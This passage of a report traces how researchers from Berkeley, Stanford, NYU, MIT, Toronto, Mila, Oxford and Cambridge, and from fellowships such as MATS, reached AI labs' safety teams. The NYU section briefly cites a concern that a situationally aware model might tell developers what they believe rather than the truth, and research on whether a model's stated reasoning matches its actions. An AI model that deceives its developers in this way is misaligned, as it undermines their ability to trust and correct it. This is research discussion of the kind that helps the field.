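Five of the six have worked at OpenAI, and three at Anthropic. Steinhardt was a postdoc at OpenAI, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, and now runs a Berkeley research group and Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company.

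Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic but soon moved to Thinking Machines Lab, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*. He is chief scientist there, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Mané, a software engineer who had studied at the University of Chicago, later built a system for funding open-source projects, according to Protocol Labs' *dandelion mane*.

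Three of the four known doctorates are from Berkeley or Stanford, but this is limited evidence for the two universities because the six were not a random sample of safety researchers, and several already had ties to OpenAI. Schulman had helped to found it six months earlier. Brockman had welcomed Christiano in May, a month before the paper appeared, and Amodei, Christiano and Olah were all on the guest list for the 2015 dinner about creating a lab. The paper may have helped Amodei, since OpenAI mentioned it when announcing his arrival that August. For the others, it is better evidence of existing connections than of how they got their jobs.

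A shared paper doesn't always lead to a job at a lab, either. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and Steinhardt, both at Berkeley, wrote another list of open problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with Nicholas Carlini of Google and Schulman. It covered making systems robust, detecting hazards, aligning systems with human aims and reducing the dangers of deploying them. Hendrycks, then a CHAI student, now directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Steinhardt stayed at Berkeley.

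### Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI

Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who teaches robots to learn, is the clearest case of a supervisor working at both a university and a lab. He had advised OpenAI since before it began, and in 2016 he took leave from Berkeley to join it full-time, according to OpenAI's *Welcome Pieter and Shivon*. He planned to combine reinforcement learning with unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data. The announcement mentions no safety work. By February 2018 he had finished his sabbatical and become an adviser again (OpenAI, 2018).

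At least one of Abbeel's students reached OpenAI before he did. Schulman was still finishing his doctorate when he helped to found the company. Jie Tang, another former member of the lab, worked at Dropbox before joining. In the spring of 2016 OpenAI announced in *Team++* that Duan, Ho and Peter Chen would join for the summer. Duan and Chen had founded a start-up together and were both working on reinforcement learning. Ho was a Stanford student, but he had earlier taught robots to tie knots, which was also one of Schulman's projects in Abbeel's lab. All three later took full-time jobs at OpenAI.

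Abbeel's time at OpenAI therefore fits the usual route from a research group to a lab quite well. But the people who took that route were reinforcement learning researchers, and none of them is on the safety rosters. Any advantage Berkeley had here was in AI research generally.

Schulman's career shows how that training could later become useful for safety. He told Manke, in an interview for Berkeley's news service, that he had arrived to study neuroscience and switched fields after a spell in Abbeel's lab, where robots were learning to fold towels. He joined OpenAI because people there would talk seriously about AI with general abilities. OpenAI's safety team began training models on human feedback, and Schulman took up that work only around the time the company finished training GPT-3, its large language model.

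Schulman learned a great deal about reinforcement learning at Berkeley, well before he applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to ChatGPT. He had also co-written *Concrete Problems* by then, so he was not new to safety, but he had not gone to Berkeley to study it.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, directs CHAI. Much of its research starts from the idea that a machine should be unsure what people want and should learn it from them. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, and his supervisors, Russell, Abbeel and Anca Dragan, described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a problem in which a robot tries to achieve a person's goals while the person helps it learn those goals. The following year they showed that a robot is more likely to let someone switch it off if it is uncertain how good the possible outcomes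 are.

Amodei and colleagues cited the cooperative approach in 2016 as a possible way to prevent harmful side effects. Safety researchers at the labs were therefore reading Berkeley's work before CHAI's students began to join them.

CHAI's *Our People* lists 22 alumni, of whom five work at the three labs: Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Michael Dennis at Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins at OpenAI. That is 23%, or between 10% and 48% after allowing for chance and for one person with no current job listed. Another five are assistant professors, and five work at AI safety non-profits.

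Scott Emmons, a former student of Russell's now at Google DeepMind, is the sixth, although the center lists him as an affiliate. All except Turner count for Berkeley under the doctorate rule. Turner studied at Oregon State University and came to Berkeley as a research fellow. The entries for Shah, Turner and Toyer list jobs on safety teams, while those for Dennis and Watkins don't include what they work on.

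Four of the six went to Google DeepMind, two to OpenAI and none to Anthropic. If only distance mattered, we would expect more of them at the San Francisco labs. Three of the four at Google DeepMind either finished at Berkeley in 2023 or later or have no date listed, so they may work in its California offices. Shah is better evidence that people from CHAI could get jobs at a distant lab, since he finished in 2020, when DeepMind's main office was in London.

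CHAI also ran a summer internship, which none of these figures include. Its 60 former interns include Beth Barnes, who later worked at OpenAI, and Matthew Rahtz, who went to DeepMind. Neel Nanda, also a former intern, is on Anthropic's early roster. His entry in the intern list still describes him as a recent Cambridge mathematics graduate, so the list can't be used to count how many interns reached a lab. His Cambridge degree makes him the second person counted for that university under the any-degree rule. None of the three took a degree at Berkeley, so neither the doctorate rule nor the any-degree rule counts them toward Berkeley's total.

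### Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan

Shah started his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, getting computers to write programs. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he joined the center in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He then worked on systems that learn to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. He is now one of the leaders of Google DeepMind's safety team.

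Shah had decided to do safety research before he joined CHAI, which then trained him in it. CHAI's main contribution may have been to let him change subject without changing university. Without such a group at Berkeley, he could have finished his original doctorate and turned to safety at a lab, or started again elsewhere. Either would probably have delayed him but might not have stopped him.

Dragan was already a professor when she joined the same lab. She announced her leave in a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, after eight years at Berkeley, where she had first worked on alignment through robotics. As AI became more capable, she felt it was time to work on alignment in industry too. She became the lab's director of AI safety and alignment while keeping her Berkeley post. She said some of her former students had become professors at MIT and Princeton, so not all of them followed her to the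 lab.

Her doctorate is from Carnegie Mellon, which would get the credit under the doctorate rule. Under the last-post rule, the credit goes to Berkeley, which seems fairer because she had run a research group there for eight years.

### Stanford's machine learning and language groups

The best example at Stanford is Steinhardt, whose supervisor was Percy Liang. Liang works on machine learning and natural language processing, according to Wikipedia's *Percy Liang*. His group was not specifically a safety group, but Steinhardt was already working on safety as a student, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

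Four of the five Stanford people in this comparison seem to have taken up safety only after leaving Stanford. Geoffrey Irving and Samuel Bowman held other jobs between their doctorates and the labs, and Amodei and Jared Kaplan were there as undergraduates. All five are prominent, though, and a full list of Stanford's alumni in the field could look quite different.

Other people went from Stanford to OpenAI to work on other things. Ho had been developing a way for machines to learn by imitation. Bob McGrew had been a doctoral candidate in Stanford's AI laboratory, then spent a decade at the software company Palantir before joining OpenAI to work on robotics.

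The two universities exchange so many people that it is hard to give either one sole credit for a researcher. Liang's doctorate is from Berkeley and Russell's is from Stanford. Dorsa Sadigh joined Stanford's faculty after a doctorate at Berkeley. Steinhardt joined Berkeley's faculty after a doctorate at Stanford, where his supervisor was someone who had trained at Berkeley.

### Safety training and later conversion

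Whether Berkeley and Stanford mattered for safety depends on what their graduates learned there. A graduate who spent a doctorate on safety may have learned both the subject and the skills at the university. If they turned to safety at a lab instead, the university taught them only the skills, which they could also have learned in a strong computer science department elsewhere.

| | Doctorate | Trained in | Took up safety |
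|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Berkeley | Program synthesis, then safety at CHAI | During the doctorate |
| Scott Emmons | Berkeley | Safety, under Russell | By the doctorate |
| Sam Toyer | Berkeley | Safety, under Russell | By the doctorate |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | Learning theory | By the doctorate, outside his main subject |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Machine learning | By the doctorate |
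| John Schulman | Berkeley | Robotics and reinforcement learning | Mainly at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Stanford | Computer science | After leaving |

Only Shah, Emmons and Toyer trained in a safety group, and all three are too recent to be on the early rosters. Christiano and Irving are the only two people on those rosters with a Berkeley or Stanford doctorate. Christiano describes his doctorate as being in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data. Brockman introduced him as a student who had written extensively about AI safety, but the prizes mentioned in the same notice were for work on optimisation and online learning.

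The known cases therefore don't support the idea that Berkeley and Stanford led early hiring because they taught safety. They trained good researchers, as MIT and Carnegie Mellon also did, and their size and location may be enough to explain their lead in that period. From 2020 there is stronger evidence that safety training mattered at Berkeley, because CHAI's students had worked on the same problems as the safety teams that hired them. The evidence for a similar effect at Stanford is much weaker, and Steinhardt is the only real example here.

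### Students who already cared about AI risk

Even for Berkeley, CHAI may deserve less credit than this suggests. Students already worried about AI may have chosen CHAI for that reason and would have reached the labs from any good university. If so, CHAI gathered future safety staff in one place without increasing their number.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that the interest came first. In their entries, eight of the 60 former interns mention effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Ten had studied at Cambridge, as many as at Berkeley. Barnes had co-founded a student society at Cambridge about humanity's long-run future. Daniel Filan, one of Russell's doctoral students, worked in 2016 with Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt on whether an advanced AI would change its own goals, which links him to the research group that several of DeepMind's early staff came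 from.

*Concrete Problems* had six authors, who also had ties that didn't depend on their universities. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk, wrote in June 2016 that four of the six were its friends and technical advisers. Steinhardt is one of these advisers, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Christiano seems the most likely to have reached OpenAI even if he had studied elsewhere, because he was already writing about safety and already knew Brockman.

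The objection is weaker for people who needed several years of training. People who worry about AI still have to learn how to do the research, and students who want to work on safety need a supervisor who will allow it. Shah was already interested in safety when he joined CHAI, but he gained most of his experience in the field afterwards.

A proper test of CHAI's effect would compare the students it accepted with similar applicants it rejected. Suppose 15% of the rejected applicants had also reached one of the three labs. At that rate, about three of CHAI's 22 students would have reached them anyway, so CHAI would have added roughly two of its five. If the rejected applicants had reached the labs at the same rate as the accepted ones, CHAI would have added none. No such comparison seems to exist, and a list of successful alumni can't show how many would have reached the labs without CHAI.

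The center may add less than its alumni list suggests, which matters a great deal to a student deciding where to study. It hardly matters to a lab looking for recruits, since the people the lab wants are at Berkeley either way.

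## How people reached the labs from MIT, NYU, Toronto, Mila, Oxford and Cambridge

NYU is the most likely of these six universities to have supplied more safety researchers than its size and location would predict. Two people on Anthropic's early roster have NYU doctorates, and two more researchers moved from NYU to Anthropic in 2022. The early people from MIT had mostly been undergraduates there, and the Toronto professors at Anthropic earned their doctorates elsewhere. People from Oxford went mainly to DeepMind, which is nearby. Cambridge has a few people spread across the three labs, and Mila so far has none.

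### MIT

Paul Christiano, Catherine Olsson and Tom Brown all studied at MIT before joining OpenAI, but none of them is known to have started a doctorate there. MIT has about 4,500 undergraduates, so these three amount to 0.67 people per 1,000 undergraduates, compared with 0.25 for Stanford (Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan) and 0.03 for Berkeley (Deep Ganguli, an Anthropic researcher who studied electrical engineering and computer science there).

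If undergraduates at the three universities had been equally likely to end up on the rosters, the chance that three or more of these six people came from MIT would have been about 1.5%. MIT's focus on technical subjects explains part of the gap. The first degrees of most people on the rosters are still unknown.

Aleksander Mądry had the most senior safety job at a lab of any MIT professor. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 2011 and returned to teach there in 2015. His early work was on the theory of algorithms. In 2011 he, Christiano (then an undergraduate) and three others wrote a prize-winning paper on maximum flow, the problem of how much can pass through a network whose connections have limited capacity.

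Mądry's group began publishing on machine learning in 2018. Much of its work deals with adversarial attacks, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a model give the wrong answer. One of the group's best-known papers trains a network to withstand the worst possible change:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the error made by a network with parameters θ. Training first searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases L the most. It then adjusts θ so that the network labels the altered image correctly.

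This research counts as safety under ETO's broad definition but falls outside alignment and interpretability. Two of the group's papers from 2021 are closer to interpretability. One describes a way to edit the rules an image classifier uses to make predictions, and the other describes a way to simplify a network's final layer so that people can find the network's mistakes.

By December 2023 Mądry was OpenAI's head of preparedness. In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum, he wrote that his team led the company's work on catastrophic risk. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to another research project, and two other executives took over the team, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, so their joint paper probably had little to do with Mądry's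 appointment.

At least one of Mądry's doctoral students, Salman, has also worked at OpenAI. He studied robust machine learning with Mądry and became a research lead there, working on more capable language models. Mądry may have helped him get the job, but Salman had spent two years at Microsoft Research before MIT and could have got it on his own.

Salman is not counted here because his job does not sound like a safety post. Safety posts may become harder to distinguish from other jobs because OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

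There is less evidence of a route from MIT to Anthropic's interpretability team. LLMpeople, an automatically compiled directory of AI researchers, lists someone with a 2017 MIT doctorate who co-wrote *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an Anthropic article about the steps a model takes to reach an answer. That person worked at Google between the doctorate and the article. One indirect move doesn't show that MIT's interpretability research led people to Anthropic.

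### NYU

Samuel Bowman modelled NYU's alignment group partly on Berkeley's CHAI. The group's recruitment notice, *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, describes plans for a "CHAI-inspired research center" to run experiments on large language models. Open Philanthropy provided the first funding. Applicants who had not started a doctorate could qualify with a few thoughtful forum posts. According to the notice, the group's head would be a less hands-on mentor in the first year because of a visiting position at Anthropic.

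About a dozen researchers had joined the group when Bowman announced it. He estimated that a couple of hundred people worldwide were working on the problem, so the group was about 6% of the field. He worried that a model's behaviour might depend on how well it understood its own situation. Training for truthfulness might teach a less aware model to tell the truth, but a sufficiently aware one might instead learn to say whatever its developers believe.

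The group planned to study this kind of problem with "sandwiching" experiments. Researchers are given a task they can't do alone and an unreliable model that has some of the knowledge they lack, and must find a way to get dependable answers from it. Another project would measure how far a model's written reasoning can differ from what it actually does.

The group's first project drew on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed at OpenAI in 2018, so an idea from a lab helped start the university group. In his announcement, Bowman also especially recommended Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to readers looking for work, along with the non-profit Redwood Research and Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley.

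Ethan Perez also came to the field through debate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he became interested in AI risk as an undergraduate, partly through the charity's website and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Proposals for debate particularly inspired him, and he took an internship at Mila. He considered leaving to start a robotics company, but a call with one of the charity's advisers helped him decide on a doctorate instead. His NYU thesis was about correcting undesirable behaviour in language models. He joined Anthropic in 2022 and later led its work on adversarial robustness.

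Ethan Perez's supervisors were Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela, not Bowman, but he continued to work with Bowman's group after joining Anthropic, according to his biography on Underline, a site for conference talks. By 2024 Bowman, Cho and Perez had published a paper together on training models with written feedback, according to the publication index dblp.

In his last year at NYU, Perez was already recruiting people to alignment research. In *Language Model Alignment Research Internships*, he sought full-time remote interns from early 2022, at $70 an hour, for projects lasting four to eight months. He expected each project to produce a paper with the intern as first author. Interns could therefore gain safety experience through NYU without enrolling there, and they would not count toward the university's total under any of the three counting rules.

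Some people trained in Bowman's language group took other jobs. Jason Phang did his doctorate under Bowman, Cho and a third supervisor, and his interests included interpretability, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Jason Phang*. LLMpeople's *Jason Phang* lists him at OpenAI, working on training, reasoning and evaluation. Some of this may be safety work, but there is too little detail to count him as safety staff.

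The two NYU graduates on Anthropic's early roster had left NYU before the alignment group existed. One of them, Amanda Askell, wrote her thesis on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that affect infinitely many people or contain infinite value. Askell writes on her page *About Me* that she worked on debate at OpenAI as a research scientist on the policy team. According to *Amanda Askell*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, she joined OpenAI in November 2018, left because she thought it was not giving safety enough priority, and joined Anthropic in March 2021.

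Deep Ganguli earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at NYU. He was then research director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and now leads research at Anthropic on how AI affects society. His work is further from alignment than Askell's, but both were core research contributors to the company's 2021 alignment paper.

These two people bring NYU's total to two doctorates on the combined roster of 52, the same as Harvard and the Australian National University. Stanford now has two as well, because unfinished doctorates count and *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) records that Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI had dropped out of a machine learning doctorate there. Neel Nanda joined Anthropic without a doctorate. With these four people placed, 37 of the 52 are still untraced under the doctorate rule.

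Olsson could be the third researcher from NYU. Wiblin and Harris say she left a neuroscience doctorate, but the university hasn't been confirmed, so this report counts her as untraced for now.

Given how many computing doctorates NYU awards, we would expect it to have at most 0.6 people on the roster. It has two, so its representation ratio is at least 3.6. If the labs had picked 52 people at random from new computing doctorates, the chance of two or more coming from NYU would have been about 11%, and the chance of three or more 2%.

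However, neither Askell's doctorate nor Ganguli's is in computing, so doctorates in all subjects are a better comparison for them. NYU has two people on the roster to Berkeley's one and awards a little over half as many doctorates, so it has almost four times as many people on the roster per doctorate. That difference depends on only three people, and the search looked specifically for NYU graduates, which made it likely to find them sooner than graduates of other universities.

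Bowman's group has continued since he left for Anthropic. Bowman says he led it from 2022 to 2024, although NYU (2026) still lists him as a leader with He He and Mengye Ren. In July 2026 the group joined a Microsoft network of outside researchers who test AI systems for weaknesses, and received a $25,000 gift. Two of its leaders are still based in New York, so the group depends less on one professor's connection to Anthropic than it did at the start.

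### Toronto

Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto trained people to build neural networks, and some of them turned to safety much later. Ilya Sutskever came to OpenAI through mainstream AI research, taking his doctorate under Hinton and working at Google before he helped found the company in 2015. He was already its chief scientist when he began leading its superalignment safety project with Jan Leike, a role he left in May 2024, as Stan notes. Chris Olah, the other Toronto student known to have reached a lab's safety staff, left the university after a year and had less to do with Hinton's group.

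Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud were both Toronto professors when they went to Anthropic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), one of Grosse's papers with Anthropic staff, is about how developers can use a limited number of tests to predict harmful responses that appear only after a model has answered far more questions. Its other authors include Leike, Kaplan and Perez.

Grosse's doctorate is from MIT and Duvenaud's is from Cambridge. The doctorate rule therefore gives Toronto no credit for either of them, while the last-post rule counts both. The choice of rule changes who counts for NYU too:

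| | Doctorate rule | Last-post rule |
|---|---|---|
| NYU | Askell, Ganguli, Perez | Askell, Bowman, Perez |
| Toronto | Sutskever | Duvenaud, Grosse, Olah |

NYU has three people under both rules. It gains Bowman, whose doctorate is from Stanford, and loses Ganguli, whose last university post was at Stanford. Toronto goes from one person to three, and none of the three is the one it had before. (It loses Sutskever because he held a short postdoctoral post at Stanford after his doctorate.)

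Counting researchers by their last university post clearly works better for Grosse and Duvenaud. Both had run research groups at Toronto for years, and Anthropic was hiring experienced researchers who had finished their doctorates long before. It works badly for Olah because he left so early. Toronto probably contributed two professors and one former student of Hinton's.

Hinton became well known for warning about AI only in 2023, when he left Google. Sutskever had finished his doctorate about ten years earlier, so unlike CHAI's students, he did not train in a safety group. Toronto helped the labs mainly by training and employing strong machine learning researchers.

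### Mila

Mila is the hardest of the six to explain because it leads many safety papers, but nobody on the early rosters is so far known to have belonged to it. The closest are David Krueger, who went from Mila to DeepMind as an intern, and Perez, who interned at Mila.

Mila's page on Ethan Perez lists him as an alumnus, so a count based on Mila's own pages would include him. The three rules used here don't count him under Mila, because he took his doctorate at NYU and went from there to Anthropic. An institute that hosts many visitors can claim many alumni who trained at other universities.

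The simplest explanation for finding nobody from Mila is that most of the 52 people are still untraced. Only 15 have been placed under the doctorate rule. Even if Mila had supplied 5% of all early safety staff, a good result for any university, a random group of 15 would have a 46% chance of including nobody from Mila.

Timing may also matter, because the count of Mila's safety papers runs to mid-2026, and people who wrote the later ones could not have joined a lab by 2022. Many of the papers may not be about alignment.

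Montreal's researchers can also do safety work without leaving the city, at LawZero, the safety organisation that Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, set up in 2025. It gives students who have doubts about helping a company build advanced AI another way to work on its dangers. LawZero also has links to former lab staff. Its website has profiles of Irving and Steinhardt, who had both worked at OpenAI.

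LawZero opened too late to affect the early rosters, but it might reduce the number of people who leave Mila for the labs from now on. Before 2025, the main alternative to the labs was an academic career. Krueger became a professor at Cambridge. His internship at DeepMind led to a paper with its safety team but not to a permanent job.

Bengio was also an adviser to OpenAI when it began, so Mila had contacts there. More people joined OpenAI from the Berkeley circle of Pieter Abbeel, another adviser, perhaps because he went to work there full-time while Bengio stayed in Montreal. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on comparing only two professors.

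### Oxford

In 2005, long before the labs existed, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study the dangers of advanced technology. He ran it until the university closed it in 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics and several other fields, and much of their work was about the long-term future in general.

The institute's influence on the labs is easier to see in what people read than in where they worked. Perez, for example, decided that AI safety was worth exploring after reading *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom wrote while running the institute. Leike held a research associate's title there but was employed at DeepMind. Neither man has an Oxford degree on record, so counting Oxford graduates misses this kind of influence.

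The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also began at Oxford and later became an independent non-profit. Its founding director, Allan Dafoe, was a professor at Yale until 2016 and studied the causes of war and peace between great powers there. He is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. Part of his work is on rules and policy, so he belongs to a wider group than the alignment researchers on the early roster.

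Yarin Gal's machine learning group at Oxford has a more technical link. Gal is known for research on uncertainty, including ways to tell when a model's answer is only a guess. Sebastian Farquhar works on alignment at Google DeepMind and is also a senior research fellow with the group. Someone with both affiliations can supervise Oxford students and introduce them to the company, much as Bowman could at NYU and Anthropic. Oxford is close to London, so this arrangement is much easier to keep up than one between New York and San Francisco.

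Iason Gabriel is on DeepMind's early roster. Future Impact's *Meet our project leads!* says he taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford before joining the company, and also worked for the United Nations in Lebanon and Sudan. He would count toward Oxford under the last-post rule, but his degrees are still untraced.

The list of project leads at Future Impact, which runs research fellowships, gives some idea of where other Oxford people in this field work. Fourteen of them have studied, taught or held a research post at Oxford, or are linked to its governance centre. Only two of the 14, Gabriel and a doctoral student in political economy, work at one of the three labs, both at Google DeepMind. Most of the others work at universities or non-profits. The list leaves out most technical researchers because the programme was recruiting mentors for philosophy and policy projects, but it suggests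 that Oxford's philosophers and governance researchers had many places to work besides the labs.

Two philosophers studied at Oxford and then NYU before joining Anthropic. Askell took a BPhil, a two-year graduate degree in philosophy, at Oxford before her NYU doctorate. According to *Carlsmith CV*, Joe Carlsmith took the same degree in 2014 and began a doctorate at NYU in 2016. He spent his second year in Oxford and finished a doctorate there instead. After working at Open Philanthropy, he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models, which Askell also works on.

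Carlsmith is hard to classify under the doctorate rule because he left a doctorate at NYU unfinished and completed another at Oxford. Counting him for both universities would credit him with two doctorates. It is more sensible to count him for Oxford, where he finished and had two supervisors for his dissertation. He and Askell were probably both doctoral students at NYU in 2016–17, but he joined Anthropic more than four years after she did, and there is no evidence that the department connected them.

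### Cambridge

Pedro Ortega, who was at DeepMind by 2017, is the only person on the early rosters with a known Cambridge doctorate. Duvenaud took his doctorate in Cambridge's machine learning group, which specialised in probabilistic methods (ways to represent the uncertainty in a model's predictions), and was a professor at Toronto before he joined Anthropic. Gal also trained in the group before moving to Oxford. The group therefore trained professors at two other universities on this list, a contribution that is not counted under the last-post rule.

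Krueger arrived as a professor in 2021, when most of the papers used for the rosters had already appeared, so students from his safety lab could hardly have been early staff. Nobody on the rosters is known to have come from the lab.

By then, Cambridge undergraduates had also begun reaching the labs through CHAI's internships in Berkeley. Nanda, a mathematics graduate, went on to Anthropic, and Beth Barnes to OpenAI.

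CHAI had as many interns from Cambridge as from Berkeley itself. Students at Cambridge seem to have become interested in AI risk through friends and societies, and then gone abroad for research experience because Cambridge had no comparable centre. Much of their research experience probably came from CHAI, and much of their mathematical training from Cambridge.

Nanda and Askell also weaken the evidence that distance determines which lab people join, since both studied near London and joined a San Francisco company. Under the any-degree rule, the San Francisco labs now have six people from Berkeley or Stanford and two from Oxford or Cambridge, while DeepMind has none from Berkeley or Stanford and one from Oxford or Cambridge. With the new names included, the p-value for a link between labs and nearby universities has risen from 0.20 to 0.33.

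### How the six compare

The table below includes people who have worked on safety at any of the three labs, whether or not they are on the early rosters. A person counts for a university if they studied there or if it was their last university before joining a lab. Askell and Carlsmith count for both NYU and Oxford, Grosse for MIT and Toronto, and Duvenaud for Toronto and Cambridge. The first year is the earliest that anyone from the university is known to have been at a lab, even if they took up safety later.

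| | People | Doctorates | Main lab | Main link | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 5 | 2 | OpenAI | First degrees, then other study or jobs | 2016 |
| NYU | 5 | 3 | Anthropic | Research on debate and a professor on leave | 2018 |
| Oxford | 5 | 1 | Google DeepMind | Research posts near London | 2018 |
| Toronto | 4 | 1 | Anthropic | Professors hired by the lab | 2015 |
| Cambridge | 4 | 2 | None | Student interest and a Berkeley internship | 2017 |
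| Mila | 0 | 0 | None | Internships | – |

Five of the six universities have nearly equal totals, so one more name could change the order. The totals also overrepresent people who are easy to trace.

NYU stands out because all five of its people went to Anthropic, on the other side of the country, and because it produces few computing doctorates for its size. The five came through more than one research group. Askell and Carlsmith were philosophers, Ganguli was a neuroscientist, and only Perez and Bowman came from language research. NYU seems to have had several separate links to Anthropic, and its alignment group explains at most the later ones.

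MIT has the second-best claim, based on its undergraduates. Three of them joined OpenAI or Anthropic early, although MIT is more than 2,000 miles from both and had no safety group to train them. Oxford's record fits its location better, since three of its five people work at Google DeepMind, which is based in London. There are no doctorate figures for Toronto, Cambridge and Mila comparable with the American ones, so it isn't possible to say whether they did better or worse than their size would predict.

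## Fellowships and the hiring of professors since 2021

Since 2021, researchers from any university have been able to join a lab after a few months in a Berkeley training programme. One of these programmes, MATS, has trained about ten times as many people as appear on the three early rosters combined. It publishes the level of its fellows' degrees but apparently not their universities, so the number from Berkeley and Stanford is unknown. Only about a quarter of the fellows have started a doctorate, so a count of doctorates misses most people who reach labs this way.

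### How MATS chooses and trains fellows

MATS pairs people who are new to AI safety with experienced researchers, who supervise them on a project for about three months. According to MATS, the first full-scale round, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors and ran for five weeks online, then eight weeks in Berkeley. By 2026 a typical round had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and that autumn MATS began running three rounds a year.

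Most fellows in the MATS summer 2026 round were to work in Berkeley, according to the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. Those who had British mentors or couldn't get a US visa could work from a London office. For its next round, MATS offers free housing and covers travel and visa costs, so living far from California is less of an obstacle than it would be for an ordinary internship.

MATS mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Anthropic mentors choose from a shared pool of applicants, and MATS says the fellows they mentor often go on to Anthropic, OpenAI or the non-profit Redwood Research. The fellowship is much like the older route from a professor's group to a lab, since fellows work with the lab's researchers before applying for a job there. The main difference is that it takes months instead of the years needed for a doctorate.

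Mentors used to review their own applicants. In winter 2023–24 they accepted 63 of 429, or 15%, although the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, according to MATS. For summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied, the first stages of review were centralised. MATS (2026) describes three stages. A language model screened the applications, then graded those that passed. For experimental research, the grade was

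0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The roughly 600 applicants with the highest grades could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. About 120 received offers, or 5% of the original applicants.

The formula does not include an applicant's university, but the university can still affect selection through references. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. Berkeley students may find these references easier to get because several such organisations are nearby, including CHAI on their own campus.

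Selection as a fellow is also a noisy measure of ability. In three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Even if MATS published each university's share of fellows, the figures would be a poor guide to which university trains the best researchers.

### Where MATS fellows studied and where they went

In winter 2023–24, 28% of fellows had a doctorate or were working on one, 30% had reached master's level, 38% bachelor's level, and 3% had not been to college. The next summer's round was similar. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd, who helps run MATS, counts 12 finished doctorates and 11 unfinished ones among 90 fellows. Even if all 23 had studied at Berkeley, the university's share of that group under the doctorate rule would be only 26%.

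Few individual cases are on record, but one shows how a fellowship can complicate the count. MATS profiles 13 former fellows on its home page and names a university for four of them. One had studied at Aachen in Germany, one at Melbourne in Australia and one at the University of Texas at Austin. The fourth, Johannes Treutlein, was a fellow in summer 2022, then started a doctorate at CHAI, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. The doctorate rule counts him for Berkeley, although he was a fellow there before he started his doctorate. He is also the first of CHAI's doctoral students traced to Anthropic.

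Two others among the 13, Nina Panickssery and Dan Valentine, also work at Anthropic, and none works at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. MATS chose these people to attract applicants, so three out of 13 is not a hiring rate. Treutlein and Panickssery had the same mentor, Evan Hubinger, who now also works at Anthropic. Marcus Hutter's students formed a similar cluster at DeepMind, so a mentor may now play the role that a doctoral supervisor once did.

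MATS lists all three labs among its alumni's employers but does not give a number for each. It reports having more than 527 alumni, 80% of whom work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier MATS survey, 49% of 72 alumni were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, a category that combines lab safety teams with non-profits. Mentors judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed in winter 2023–24 had the ability to get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year, though some of them may never have applied.

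Even a low hiring rate would matter because the programme is large. If one in ten of the 527 had joined the three labs, that would be 53 people, one more than the combined early roster.

Some of these people would have reached the labs without MATS. When fellows from winter 2023–24 were asked what they would have done that season without the programme, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment, and only 13% said independent research with a mentor. The programme therefore seems to have given many fellows a mentor they would not otherwise have had, including some already committed to alignment.

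123 alumni replied to a 2025 survey by MATS. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A good university department offers the same things. Satisfied alumni were probably more likely to reply, but the answers suggest that a fellowship can partly replace a well-known university for someone who didn't attend one.

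### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Anthropic Fellows Program leads more directly to a job. Anthropic started it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, with its own researchers as mentors. Anthropic says more than 35% of past fellows have since joined the company to work full-time on safety, which would be about four or five people in a group the size of the pilot. According to a copy of the job advert, 25–50% of fellows in earlier groups received full-time offers.

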